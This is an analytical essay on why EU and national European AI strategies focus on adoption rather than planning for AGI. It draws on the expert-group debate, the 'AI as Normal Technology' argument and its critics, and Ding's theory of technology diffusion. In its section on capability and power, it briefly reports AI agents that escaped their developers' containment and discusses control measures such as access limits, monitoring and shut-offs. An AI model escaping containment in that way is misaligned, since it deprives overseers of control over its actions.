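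Germany wants to compete at the frontier. The roadmap calls for at least three European frontier laboratories by 2028 and, by 2030, a leading model built in Germany or elsewhere in Europe with German participation. The stated reasons for the model are the value it could create and the investors it could attract. All the federal measures depend on available money. In May 2026 the roadmap had no plans for more disruptive AI, though the ministry describes it as a living process, so such plans could be added later.

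The government's tone became more urgent within six months. In the summer, its National Security Council set up an AI task force under the digital ministry, as dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* reported on 2 November. The task force warned that Germany had twelve to eighteen months to make the decisions that would keep it competitive with the United States and China.

Despite the task force's origin and deadline, the targets that dpa-AFX listed are about adoption rather than a sudden leap in capability. By 2030, at least 80 per cent of large companies and 55 per cent of smaller ones should use AI, and 90 per cent of federal authorities should use at least one AI application for their core work. The task force wants the number of AI start-ups to triple, whereas the target in the May roadmap was for it to quadruple, though the two may use different baselines. The task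 force appears to believe both that the race is short and that AI is a normal technology, which is consistent if the winners of the next eighteen months keep their customers for decades.

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, came closer to describing AI as transformative in his speech at the government's digital summit that day. According to *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, an article by the digital-rights outlet Netzpolitik, he spoke of an "epochal change" that would cause a huge shift of power and resources. He also called AI a general-purpose technology that would let people increasingly automate problem-solving in every area of society. Netzpolitik complained that the summit then left hardly any room to discuss how politics should shape that shift.

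In remarks quoted in dpa's *Digitalgipfel* (2026), Merz also argued that Germany's institutions move at the pace of human life, and that they are slow because they deliberate, not because they are unable to act. This principle is attractive if AI spreads over decades, but it would be much harder to keep if AI could replace most office work in a few years, because people would lose their incomes while the institutions deliberated.

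His other remarks were closer to the roadmap. In a FinanzNachrichten report, *Digitalgipfel*, he described AI as perhaps a once-in-a-century opportunity for German industry and promised to quadruple computing capacity by 2030. He also announced that Germany had created an AI security institute. He said it would help make AI systems trustworthy and that trust was an advantage for German business, so the institute's purpose may be narrower than studying AGI.

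Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the news agency that the world without paid work that Elon Musk predicts was not inevitable, because people can shape the process, and that he did not want to live in it. His confidence in human control is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But a government may still need a plan for an outcome it doesn't want, as it does for floods. In his opening remarks, reported in Deutschlandfunk's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung* (2026), Wildberger said that the biggest risk was to move too slowly and decide nothing. He meant that Germany would become more dependent on others and miss out on growth.

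### Other member states

Adoption is a common aim in other member states too. Italy organised its strategy for 2024 to 2026 around research, public administration, companies and training. Spain's 2024 strategy set aside €1.5 billion for measures including supercomputing, language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages, and the use of AI by smaller firms. The Dutch and Swedish examples are advice to government rather than official strategies. In 2021, the Dutch government's scientific advisers recommended that it treat AI as a "system technology", comparable to the steam engine and electricity. In 2024, a Swedish government commission warned that the country was falling behind and proposed measures to catch up.

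Poland's 2020 AI policy estimated that AI could add up to 2.65 percentage points a year to GDP growth, twice the French commission's upper figure. It also estimated that AI would make it possible to automate about 49 per cent of working time in Poland by 2030, while creating better-paid jobs. Taken literally, these estimates imply enormous change within ten years, but the policy does not treat them as a reason for special preparation.

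These texts differ in age and status, and the Polish and Dutch ones predate ChatGPT. They show what governments wanted from AI at the time, but they are weaker evidence of what those governments expect now. They also contain little about defence and intelligence planning, much of which is secret.

### The British comparison

The United Kingdom, outside the EU since 2020, published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for the government, which accepted his 50 recommendations. They include more computing power, easier planning permission for data centres, better access to public data, and wider use of AI in companies and public services. Most, including these, would suit a normal technology. At the launch, the government cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a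 year, only slightly above the French commission's upper figure.

Clifford made a stronger assumption about capability, writing that AI would be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029 if progress continued at the rate of the previous five years. He also recommended that the government keep supporting the AI Safety Institute. The government created the institute in 2023 to study the most advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

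Someone who read only Britain's adoption targets would underestimate how seriously the state took advanced AI. The same could be true of France or Germany, whose newer institutes have narrowed the contrast with Britain since 2023.

One comparison can't show why Britain moved first. It had left the EU, but it also had close intelligence ties with the United States and was home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories. Studying advanced AI also doesn't make a government ready for it. If an institute finds that a model can do most office work, ministers still have to decide how to replace the income tax that office workers pay.

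## Why the strategies are written this way

Neither the Commission nor any European government has explained in its strategy why it has no plan for AGI. Any explanation is therefore partly a guess, but readers can check it against what officials wrote, when they wrote it and whom they consulted. There are seven plausible explanations. Officials may have considered AGI and dismissed it. The EU may lack the legal powers to act, or its budget may be too rigid. The Commission may have consulted one industry at a time. Europe may be better placed to use AI than to build it. Few officials may be able to judge claims about frontier models. The people who advise them may distrust Silicon Valley.

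Only some of these explanations would also justify the strategies. Good evidence that AGI is far off would be a reason to plan around adoption, but a budget timetable would not, even if it fully explained why the Commission wrote what it did.

### A judgement that nobody wrote down

If officials had considered AGI and judged it too unlikely or too uncertain to plan for, their strategies would likely include a probability, a range of dates, or at least an argument. The French AI Commission came closest in 2024, when it described AI that surpasses people at everything as hypothetical. But the Commission was only advising the government, and it also urged France to prepare for AI smarter than people.

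The European Commission's strategies do not argue that AGI is remote, and the Commission and its President would hardly have made the forecasts they did in 2025 if they had concluded that it was. The Commission may have considered the question in internal papers, but its strategies refer to none.

The Commission did once put a closely related question to a group of experts, and several of the people involved have described what happened.

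### The expert group's quarrel over long-term risk

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts, including the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, to write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, part of a European Parliament volume, Metzinger (2018) urged political institutions to take up the debate on AI because the time for applying ethics to it was running out.

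The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published a draft in December 2018 with a short section on longer-term concerns. It covered AI with subjective experience, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The experts called these concerns speculative and perhaps very improbable, but thought the possible harm great enough to justify spending resources on reducing the uncertainty. They explained in a footnote that self-improvement worried them because each generation of AGI would build the next, so even goals that the designers had put in carefully might not survive. They warned that the section was "highly controversial" among them and asked the public for its views.

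Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members argued about AGI until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they could not agree on whether AGI was one. She reports that AGI was also among the subjects that most sharply divided the more than 500 members of the public who commented.

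The section was gone when the guidelines came out in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members of the group, reported in *No red lines* that only a footnote was left. According to the footnote, some members saw superintelligence and similar possibilities as long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

Metzinger blamed industry for the weaknesses of the guidelines. In slides for a European Parliament event that March, he called them "strongly industry-dominated" and short-sighted, and listed AGI among the issues they left unsolved (Metzinger, 2019). He wrote in an op-ed, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, that they "ignore long-term risks", though he also thought they were the best in the world. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 representatives of companies and their lobbying associations in the group, and four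 experts in ethics. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) wrote that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" were still dismissing artificial consciousness when the guidelines appeared.

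The evidence of industry pressure is stronger for the dispute over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report that company representatives pushed the group to delete the term. On long-term risks, they report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section stayed. They don't identify who described the threat, and they include no comment from either academic. They mention that Floridi had recently wanted to advise Google on ethics, but he was not in the group as a company representative.

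Smuha's account is also evidence against a simple explanation based on industry capture. She writes that the dividing lines on AGI often did not follow the interests that members represented, and that no single interest could impose its views because the group worked by consensus. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but none did. People worried about long-term risk were also represented, since Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was one of the 52 members (CSER). However, Smuha is defending a process she helped to run, so she is not a neutral witness.

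Consensus probably also gave a determined minority more power to remove paragraphs than to add them, though she doesn't discuss this. The rules allowed a vote only if consensus failed. When everyone has to accept a text, a contested subject can shrink to a footnote even if many members think it important. So the episode is weak evidence that Europe considered AGI and rejected it, because the experts who considered it failed to agree and published what they could agree on.

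It is hard to say how much this affected later strategies. The Commission drew on the guidelines for its 2020 White Paper, which does not mention AGI. But the guidelines were voluntary advice to practitioners, and by April 2025 the Commission was writing about AGI in its own publications.

### Distrust of forecasts, and the Paris summit

Distrust of Silicon Valley's forecasts is common among organisations that try to influence European policy. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accept that long-term risks are serious but object that AGI gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, calls the timing and nature of AGI "purely speculative" and advises readers to examine the financial interests behind the debate on existential risk. But a volume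 from FEPS (2026), the social democrats' European think tank, includes the view that AGI "cannot be ruled out" and that AI might develop a controlling power beyond human abilities.

Part of this distrust comes from a quarrel between researchers. People in AI ethics mostly study present harms such as biased software, while people in AI safety mostly study the risk of losing control of much more capable systems. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, finds that demands for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, which fears that talk of extinction distracts from its own concerns. He cites two preliminary studies that suggest otherwise. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew during 2023, after warnings of extinction had filled the news. In the other, an experiment, people became more supportive of tackling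 ethical problems after being exposed to AI safety concerns. Häggström acknowledges that he sides with AI safety, and he calls the evidence inconclusive. If the evidence holds up, fear of distraction is a poor reason to avoid the subject of AGI, though it could help explain why some advisers do.

The Commission itself shows little of this distrust. At the Paris summit of February 2025, von der Leyen did not use the term AGI, but she repeated AI companies' prediction of near-human reasoning within a year without questioning it. She then said that earlier summits had built a consensus on safety and that this one was "focused on action". The action included €200 billion of AI investment, with a focus on industrial and "mission-critical" uses.

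This change of tone extended beyond Europe. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the same summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Two speeches are limited evidence about a whole conference, but both suggest that leaders in Paris neglected the more extreme possibilities less because they thought the forecasts were hype than because they were optimistic about business.

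A habit of thinking of AI as gradual may matter more than distrust. In her 2019 article, Smuha expected AI to change society profoundly, but "in more slow and subtle ways" than films suggest. This is close to the view of AI as a normal technology, and she stated it as background rather than arguing for it. Someone who starts from that view can repeat a startling forecast and still plan for slow change. It is not known how many officials share it.

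### Legal powers and the seven-year budget

The EU can make rules for the single market, support industry and fund research, but defence and most taxation stay with the member states. If these limits shaped the strategies, we would expect the Commission to treat almost any subject as a matter of markets, industry or research.

The European Commission funds industry and has no army, and even its plans for defence reflect this. After suggesting that frontier models could bring military superiority, the Commission lists its responses in the annexes to the Apply AI Strategy. It will support command-and-control systems through the European Defence Fund, provide secure computing for training military models, and pay for cybersecurity tools.

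Legal limits on the EU's powers explain much of the vocabulary of its strategies, but they aren't the main reason for the gaps. France and Germany have the powers the EU lacks, yet their strategies say much the same thing and contain no plans for tax receipts or household incomes after AGI.

The budget also constrains the strategies. Officials designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and, by von der Leyen's account, allocated about 90 per cent of it in advance. New ideas have to fit existing programmes, which makes it much easier to fund pilot projects, networks and competitions with a known cost than to reserve money for something that may never happen.

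The annexes fit this explanation well. The Commission lists about seventy actions, each with a target or starting date no later than the last quarter of 2027, when the current budget ends. No action depends on how capable AI turns out to be. For example, the Commission doesn't promise extra money for displaced workers if a model passes a certain test.

Politicians might have chosen the same dates anyway, because they like results before the next election. A rigid budget also can't explain why cheap preparations are missing, such as publishing a scenario or agreeing on a list of warning signs. National parliaments generally vote on budgets every year, yet national strategies lack these preparations too.

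In her May 2025 speech, von der Leyen complained that EU money takes years to arrive, so the Union ends up funding the priorities of several years ago. She also said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. By her account, the budget's slowness is a fault to correct and gives Europe no reason to expect slow change.

### Whom the Commission asked

The Commission prepared Apply AI by holding "structured dialogues" with people from particular sectors. It lists 17 such meetings, which drew about 3,100 participants in all, though some people may have attended more than one.

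| Sector | Meetings open to all, with approximate attendance | Meetings for experts only, with approximate attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility, transport and automotive | 400 and 500 | None |
| Public sector | 800 | None |
| Energy | 280 and 250 | None |
| Healthcare | 200 | 30 |
| Agriculture and food | 200 | None |
| Climate and environment | 180 | None |
| Culture and creative industries | 100 | 30 |
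| Defence, security and space | None | 30 |
| Robotics | None | 30 |
| Electronic communications | None | 25 |
| Pharmaceuticals | None | 25 |
| Manufacturing | None | 15 and 10 |

The Commission also held two high-level dialogues in the summer of 2025. In one, about 50 people, including chief executives, discussed healthcare and the public sector. The other covered eight sectors and had about 20 participants, including chief executives and representatives of consumers and employees. None of the 19 meetings was specifically about frontier models or employment across the economy.

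The strategy covers almost exactly the sectors that were invited to the meetings. Its eleven sectors are the twelve in the table, with pharmaceuticals merged into healthcare, and more than fifty of the seventy or so actions belong to one of them. One would expect this from such meetings, because a hospital manager who is asked what AI could do for hospitals will talk about screening, and the Commission now plans a network of screening centres. Nobody at such a meeting is responsible for asking what happens if AI can do most office work in all twelve sectors at once.

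The dialogues probably didn't cause the choice, though. Von der Leyen had already told the Paris summit that Europe should focus on bringing AI to particular industries, and 15 of the 17 sector meetings took place after that. Draghi had recommended the same thing in 2024. So the Commission seems to have chosen the approach first and then asked each sector for the details.

The Commission could also add topics that no sector meeting had been called to discuss. The annexes include the Frontier AI Initiative, the Commission's competition to build open frontier models, although there was no dialogue on frontier AI. The idea may have come from elsewhere, such as the Commission's written consultation that spring. Sector meetings can explain why the strategy has so much about farms and hospitals, but the Commission could still have added a chapter on AGI.

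### What Europe can win, and what officials can judge

Europe's weak position in frontier AI gives it a practical reason to focus on adoption. Negele and colleagues estimate that European models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones in late 2025. They also estimate that Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75 per cent for the United States, and that EU start-ups attracted 6 per cent of global venture funding for AI.

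European leaders give this reason themselves, so it needs less inference than the others. In Paris, von der Leyen rejected the idea of chasing other countries' strengths and wanted Europe to "invest in what we can do best". This reasoning predates the adoption programme. In an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger said that Europe had already lost to China and the United States in some areas, though nobody wanted to admit it. The idea had been that ethically trustworthy AI would become the selling point that put Europe back in front. The selling point has since moved towards industrial know-how, but in both cases Europe was looking for an area where its rivals had not already won.

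This is a respectable argument for spending money on adoption, although Negele and colleagues judge that Europe also lags in turning AI into productivity gains across the economy. The argument doesn't fit the gigafactories or Germany's hopes for European frontier laboratories, unless governments are hedging in case they can catch up.

Being behind in AI is no reason for Europe to leave AGI out of its strategies. If American companies build AGI first, the United States can regulate them directly or buy from them at home, but Europe would depend on a foreign supplier and would need a plan in case the supplier raised its prices or the US government cut off access. Industrial weakness can explain how Europe spends its money, but on its own it makes the lack of a contingency plan harder to justify.

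Lack of knowledge may explain some of that gap. Negele and colleagues argue that because Europe has no leading frontier companies, its policymakers often depend on outside sources, which makes technical claims harder to assess. *Europe's AI delusion*, a Politico commentary on a draft of the Commission's 2018 strategy, was much harsher. It reported that everyone consulted was unhappy with the draft, but thought the subject too complex and the drafters "too novice" to do better. These remarks were anonymous, and the critic who relayed them wanted Europe to match China's ambition and complained that only two of the draft's 14 pages were about building capacity. The Commission has since hired AI specialists, so the "too novice" remark may no longer be fair.

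Officials who can't assess a forecast may still repeat it, but they probably won't work out what follows from it. The Commission's record seems to fit this pattern, from von der Leyen's unsourced forecast to the change in its definition of AGI.

But expertise doesn't seem to be enough to change how the strategies are written. The French AI Commission had plenty of it and still made no plan in case its jobs forecast was wrong. Britain has more government expertise on frontier models than any other European country, yet its action plan is also mostly about adoption.

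### AGI as a reason to build data centres

The AI Continent Action Plan is a hard case for all these explanations, because a good explanation has to account for two conflicting parts of the same document. In April 2025 the Commission cited progress towards AGI in the plan as a reason to build gigafactories, but it planned for workers, regulation and public services without taking that forecast into account.

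The strategies do not reflect a considered judgement that AGI is too unlikely to plan for, because officials who had reached that judgement would not have used AGI to justify gigafactories. Distrust of the AGI forecast has the same problem as an explanation, unless officials privately doubted the forecast but thought the word "AGI" would help win money for computers. That is possible, but nothing on the record supports it. The sector dialogues also explain little, since they were meant to inform a different strategy and half of the sector meetings had not yet taken place.

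Europe's industrial position is a better explanation if the Commission had not given up on developing frontier AI. The Commission would then see AGI as a product that Europe might help to make, and would mention it when discussing the equipment needed to build it. The EU's legal powers and budget also help explain why AGI appears there. The EU can support data centres and start-ups, so a forecast of AGI is useful in that discussion, but it has little money or authority to deal with lost income tax.

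The chapter on workers is harder to explain this way. The EU already pays for training and studies the labour market. No treaty or budget rule prevented the Commission from adding a paragraph on what to do if AI learned the new jobs as quickly as the trainees did.

Limited knowledge and divided responsibility probably best explain that omission. Negele and colleagues find that EU work on AI is spread across several Commission departments with limited coordination. If one team writes about computing and another about skills, each chapter can be sensible without anyone checking whether the two teams assumed the same future. An official who borrowed the AGI forecast to support the case for data centres might miss a clash that would be clear to someone who had worked through the forecast. This is an inference from the finished text, and the drafts or the people who wrote them could prove it wrong.

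If this explanation is right, the strategies are weak evidence about whether AGI is likely, because rigid budgets, sector meetings, scarce expertise and divided drafting would have produced much the same documents whether AGI was five years away or fifty. The plans may still be sensible, since officials can arrive at a sensible plan for reasons unrelated to its merits. But a good defence of planning around adoption would have to show that AGI is a poor basis for strategy, and the documents contain no such argument.

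## The case against building strategy on AGI

The best-known version of the argument missing from Europe's strategies is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but claim that the economic effects would still take decades because most of the delay comes after the laboratory work is done.

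### Four steps from research to economic effect

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan splits the path from a new method to its full benefit into four steps. First, researchers develop the method, such as the large language model. Second, a company turns it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Third, individuals begin to use the product, perhaps to make simple apps. Fourth, people and organisations change how they work to get that benefit, as factory owners did with electric motors.

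Different factors limit the speed of each step. Research progress depends on hardware, money, and whether researchers look beyond fashionable ideas. For example, the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. But these limits matter least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which they think would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Products take longer because a system that usually works is often not good enough. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, which improved the cars further. The process took over two decades because a driving mistake, unlike a chess mistake, can kill someone.

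Tests can hide how poorly an AI system works in practice. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly give little weight to GPT-4's reported place in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, because exams don't measure well how someone prepares a legal filing.

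Individuals adopt a product only as fast as they change their habits. According to a September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users turned to them on any given day. Organisations can be slower still. American air traffic controllers rely on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

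Narayanan and Kapoor find it implausible that AI will suddenly automate a large part of the economy. They add that once AI makes a task cheap, people move to tasks AI can't yet do, so the work that counts as economically valuable keeps changing.

### Whether AI could speed its own spread

The most direct reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may deliberate for a long time over a sepsis tool, but many of its doctors already ask ChatGPT to check treatment plans without waiting for the hospital's approval. A chatbot fits easily into existing work because people can consult it as they would an assistant.

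In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this kind of evidence by looking at what doctors use AI for. In one American survey, a majority of doctors used it, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12 per cent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

This is a good answer for today's AI but a weaker one for AGI. Much of what slows reorganisation is office work, such as connecting new software to old, rewriting procedures and training staff. AGI could by definition do most of it. Factory owners had to work out how to use electric motors by trial and error, whereas a firm with AGI could get much of the planning done in days. Permits, building work and public trust would still take time, but a forecast of decades based on how electricity and computers spread may be too long.

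AI might also differ from past technologies by doing research to improve itself. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that people might soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor. He co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The AI Futures Project expects such a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. It argues that AI laboratories face few of the obstacles that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals, because their staff are skilled at using AI, regulators mostly leave them alone, and they can use new models at once.

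Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if AI could design better AI, the later steps would remain, such as winning a hospital's trust or a regulator's approval. But they concede in a note to their AI as Normal Technology guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. The American journalist Derek Thompson, who calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI, worries about the same possibility.

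The concession matters for Europe because von der Leyen warned about self-improving models in September 2026. If she was right that these models are close enough to need slowing down, the best argument for her economic programme is weaker.

Both sides expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, but they mean different things by "gradually". The AI Futures Project compares the growth it expects to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. The EU sets its budgets for seven years at a time, so even a change that takes five years is sudden for it.

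Other critics accept the slow timetable but reject the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan and Kapoor as expecting something close to AGI over the next few decades. When machines took over physical work, people turned to mental work, and it isn't clear what they would turn to if machines did that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would increasingly direct and supervise AI, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They expect firms to want this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. But if AI became reliable enough to supervise other AI, firms would have little reason to pay people to do it unless the law required them to.

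### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a sufficiently capable AI would inevitably escape human control. They distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. An AI bookkeeper might work out how to empty a company's accounts, but it can't do so if it can only read invoices. Many people who fear superintelligence think nobody could keep it from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead restrict its access, audit and monitor it, and install automatic shut-offs, as engineers do with other risky systems.

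Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that control of this kind "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The escaped agents that von der Leyen described in September 2026 suggest otherwise. Those agents were far from superintelligent, yet their developers failed to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that they never relied on a single barrier, and that engineers learn from failures that do limited damage. But that answer assumes that early failures will be small, and that companies will respond by giving AI less access even when more access is profitable.

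There is some evidence that companies will deploy AI cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, did better in the market for self-driving cars than its more aggressive rival Cruise, whose licence regulators revoked. They acknowledge that social media turned out differently, because it is much harder to prove that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm. AI that runs parts of an office could resemble either case. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it does not cover the Commission's plans for AI in defence.

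Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs but not their argument about misuse, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. To limit misuse, they rely on defenders using the same AI to find and fix weaknesses. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and will be at real risk.

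### What Europe has taken from the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. European governments agree with the description and act on the prediction, though they have never defended the prediction.

If decades pass between a new capability and its effects, the AI Continent Action Plan could be right both to forecast AGI and to propose modest measures for workers. This prediction would be the best available defence of the plan, but the Commission would have needed to explain why AGI would spread as slowly as electricity.

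European governments follow only part of the recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help AI spread by paying for things that businesses tend to underfund, such as training, open public data and a reliable electricity grid. Much of this is in the EU's programme. But Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the European regulatory principle of treating whole fields, such as hiring, as high-risk. Using AI to reject job applicants carries very different risks from using it to scan their forms.

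The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is about resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They recommend early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and a stronger safety net for people who lose from automation. They also tell policymakers to be readier to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government therefore can't cite them as a reason to have no plan for AGI.

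Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that help only if superintelligence is coming and do damage if it isn't. Their main example is nonproliferation, meaning measures that keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences for developers or bans on models that anyone can download. If AI is a normal technology, these measures strengthen a few large companies, and a flaw in one company's model becomes a flaw in everything built on it. If superintelligence is coming, releasing powerful models to everyone could be the worse mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work here and cautiously favour openness. The Commission also chose openness with its competition to build open frontier models.

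Narayanan and Kapoor also reject attempts to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events to base it on. This is a fair criticism of precise figures, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on preparation, and spending nothing also carries risk. They call their own forecast the median outcome, which leaves plenty of room for faster progress.

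Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone can, without contradiction, believe their economic argument and reject their safety argument. Thompson does, and von der Leyen seems to as well. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably welcome her proposals on early warning. They would object if her talks with the laboratories led to a power to block new models, because that power would restrict companies for harms that other people might cause.

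### Ding's history of technology and power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that a country gains economic leadership more by adopting a general-purpose technology across many industries than by inventing it first. The reviews collected in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discuss his evidence.

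Ding's main case is the rise of the United States past Britain in the late nineteenth century. American firms applied basic chemical processes across many industries, and machine tools, which shape metal parts, spread widely through American factories. Germany had the leading chemists, which should have given it an advantage under the usual theory that a country becomes dominant by leading in a new industry. Ding attributes success in spreading technology to education that produces many ordinary engineers who can adapt it, as well as a few brilliant inventors. Japan is his example of a country that led in invention but fell short. Its firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

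Nineteenth-century America is an encouraging precedent for Europe because it came out ahead without leading in chemistry, but Ding's theory doesn't predict that Europe will do the same. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy because it has a broad base of skills, and Europe would need a broader one. His theory also suggests that training engineers to adapt AI to particular industries matters more than the EU's courses in basic AI literacy.

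The reviewer Daniel Drezner finds Ding's book persuasive about the past but of limited use for the future, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. He also complains that it leaves out politics, saying little about how governments should deal with those who lose out when a technology spreads. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which institutions help a technology spread, because otherwise researchers could look at the successful countries and call their institutions good. Ding's comparison of a larger group of countries is a partial answer. In a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding also limited his claim, saying he was trying to explain how technology gave Britain economic leadership, if technology was the driving force, and not everything about the country's rise.

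Wei and Solingen raise two further questions that matter more for Europe: whether dependence on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks, and whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers quickly. Dependence is the clearer problem, because European firms usually rent frontier models, whereas American factories owned their machine tools and Venice's printers owned their presses.

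### A region behind at the frontier

Edoardo Campanella, a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, makes a similar argument about Europe in a column in Gulf Times. He thinks Europe is too far behind to lead in inventing AI, but could still win in the long term by using it widely. He therefore argues that governments should spend less on elite laboratories and more on digital infrastructure and industry-specific AI skills. Electricity took more than 20 years to overtake steam in American manufacturing, which suggests that late starters have time to catch up.

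Simple arithmetic strengthens his case. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe's models were up to a year behind the leaders in late 2025. If an economy needs 20 years to reorganise around AI, that lag would add at most a year, while reorganising in 15 years would save five. European firms could also use other countries' models, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the freely available ones only a few months behind the best.

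The arithmetic no longer holds if the best model can also do the reorganising. A country with a year's lead in AI might then use that year to rebuild its firms and develop still better models, widening its lead. The arithmetic also fails if Europe loses access to the best models. Campanella acknowledges that in the worst case countries that lag in AI could be "deprived of frontier technologies altogether". He wants Europe to concentrate on adoption now while it improves its funding and loosens some of its rules, so that it can compete at the frontier later. Europe would still be exposed to a loss of access until its own alternative was ready.

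### The scientists' letter

Some sceptics think the Commission already takes AGI too seriously. On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published an open letter from scientists in Europe, the UK and North America, as reported in MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her May 2025 claim that AI would approach human reasoning "next year". According to RTÉ, they also asked her to scrutinise companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence.

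The campaign group had used a freedom-of-information request to find the claim's source. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission's sources were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three run companies that gain when people expect rapid progress. In the text reposted by peberanek (2025) in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, the signatories dismissed the statements as marketing driven by "profit-motive and ideology".

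The disclosure is embarrassing for the Commission. European regulators wouldn't approve a medicine on the word of the manufacturer's chief executive.

But a forecast can come from industry and still be true. The executives have a motive to exaggerate, but they also see new models before anyone else. The signatories called von der Leyen's claim unscientific and inaccurate. Its origin supports the first charge, but the second depends on what AI can do. One can also question the other side's motives. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but the essay could still be right.

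The demand for impartial evidence is reasonable even if the executives were right, because the Commission couldn't have known that from their word alone. The demand was still relevant in September 2026, when von der Leyen again repeated what the heads of AI companies had told her. This time they wanted to slow down, which is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, though a warning can also advertise a product's power. In both cases, the Commission would need its own way to check what the executives said.

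### Hype and the push for adoption

*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) extends the criticism to adoption, arguing that the Commission has been as uncritical about the usefulness of generative AI as about AGI. Shrishak works for the group that published the letter, which more than 200 people had signed by the time the article appeared. The article finds the same credulity in the claim by Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, that machines now surpass people in intelligence. It also emphasises the drawbacks of AI, including electricity use. Data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, before the expansion that the EU plans.

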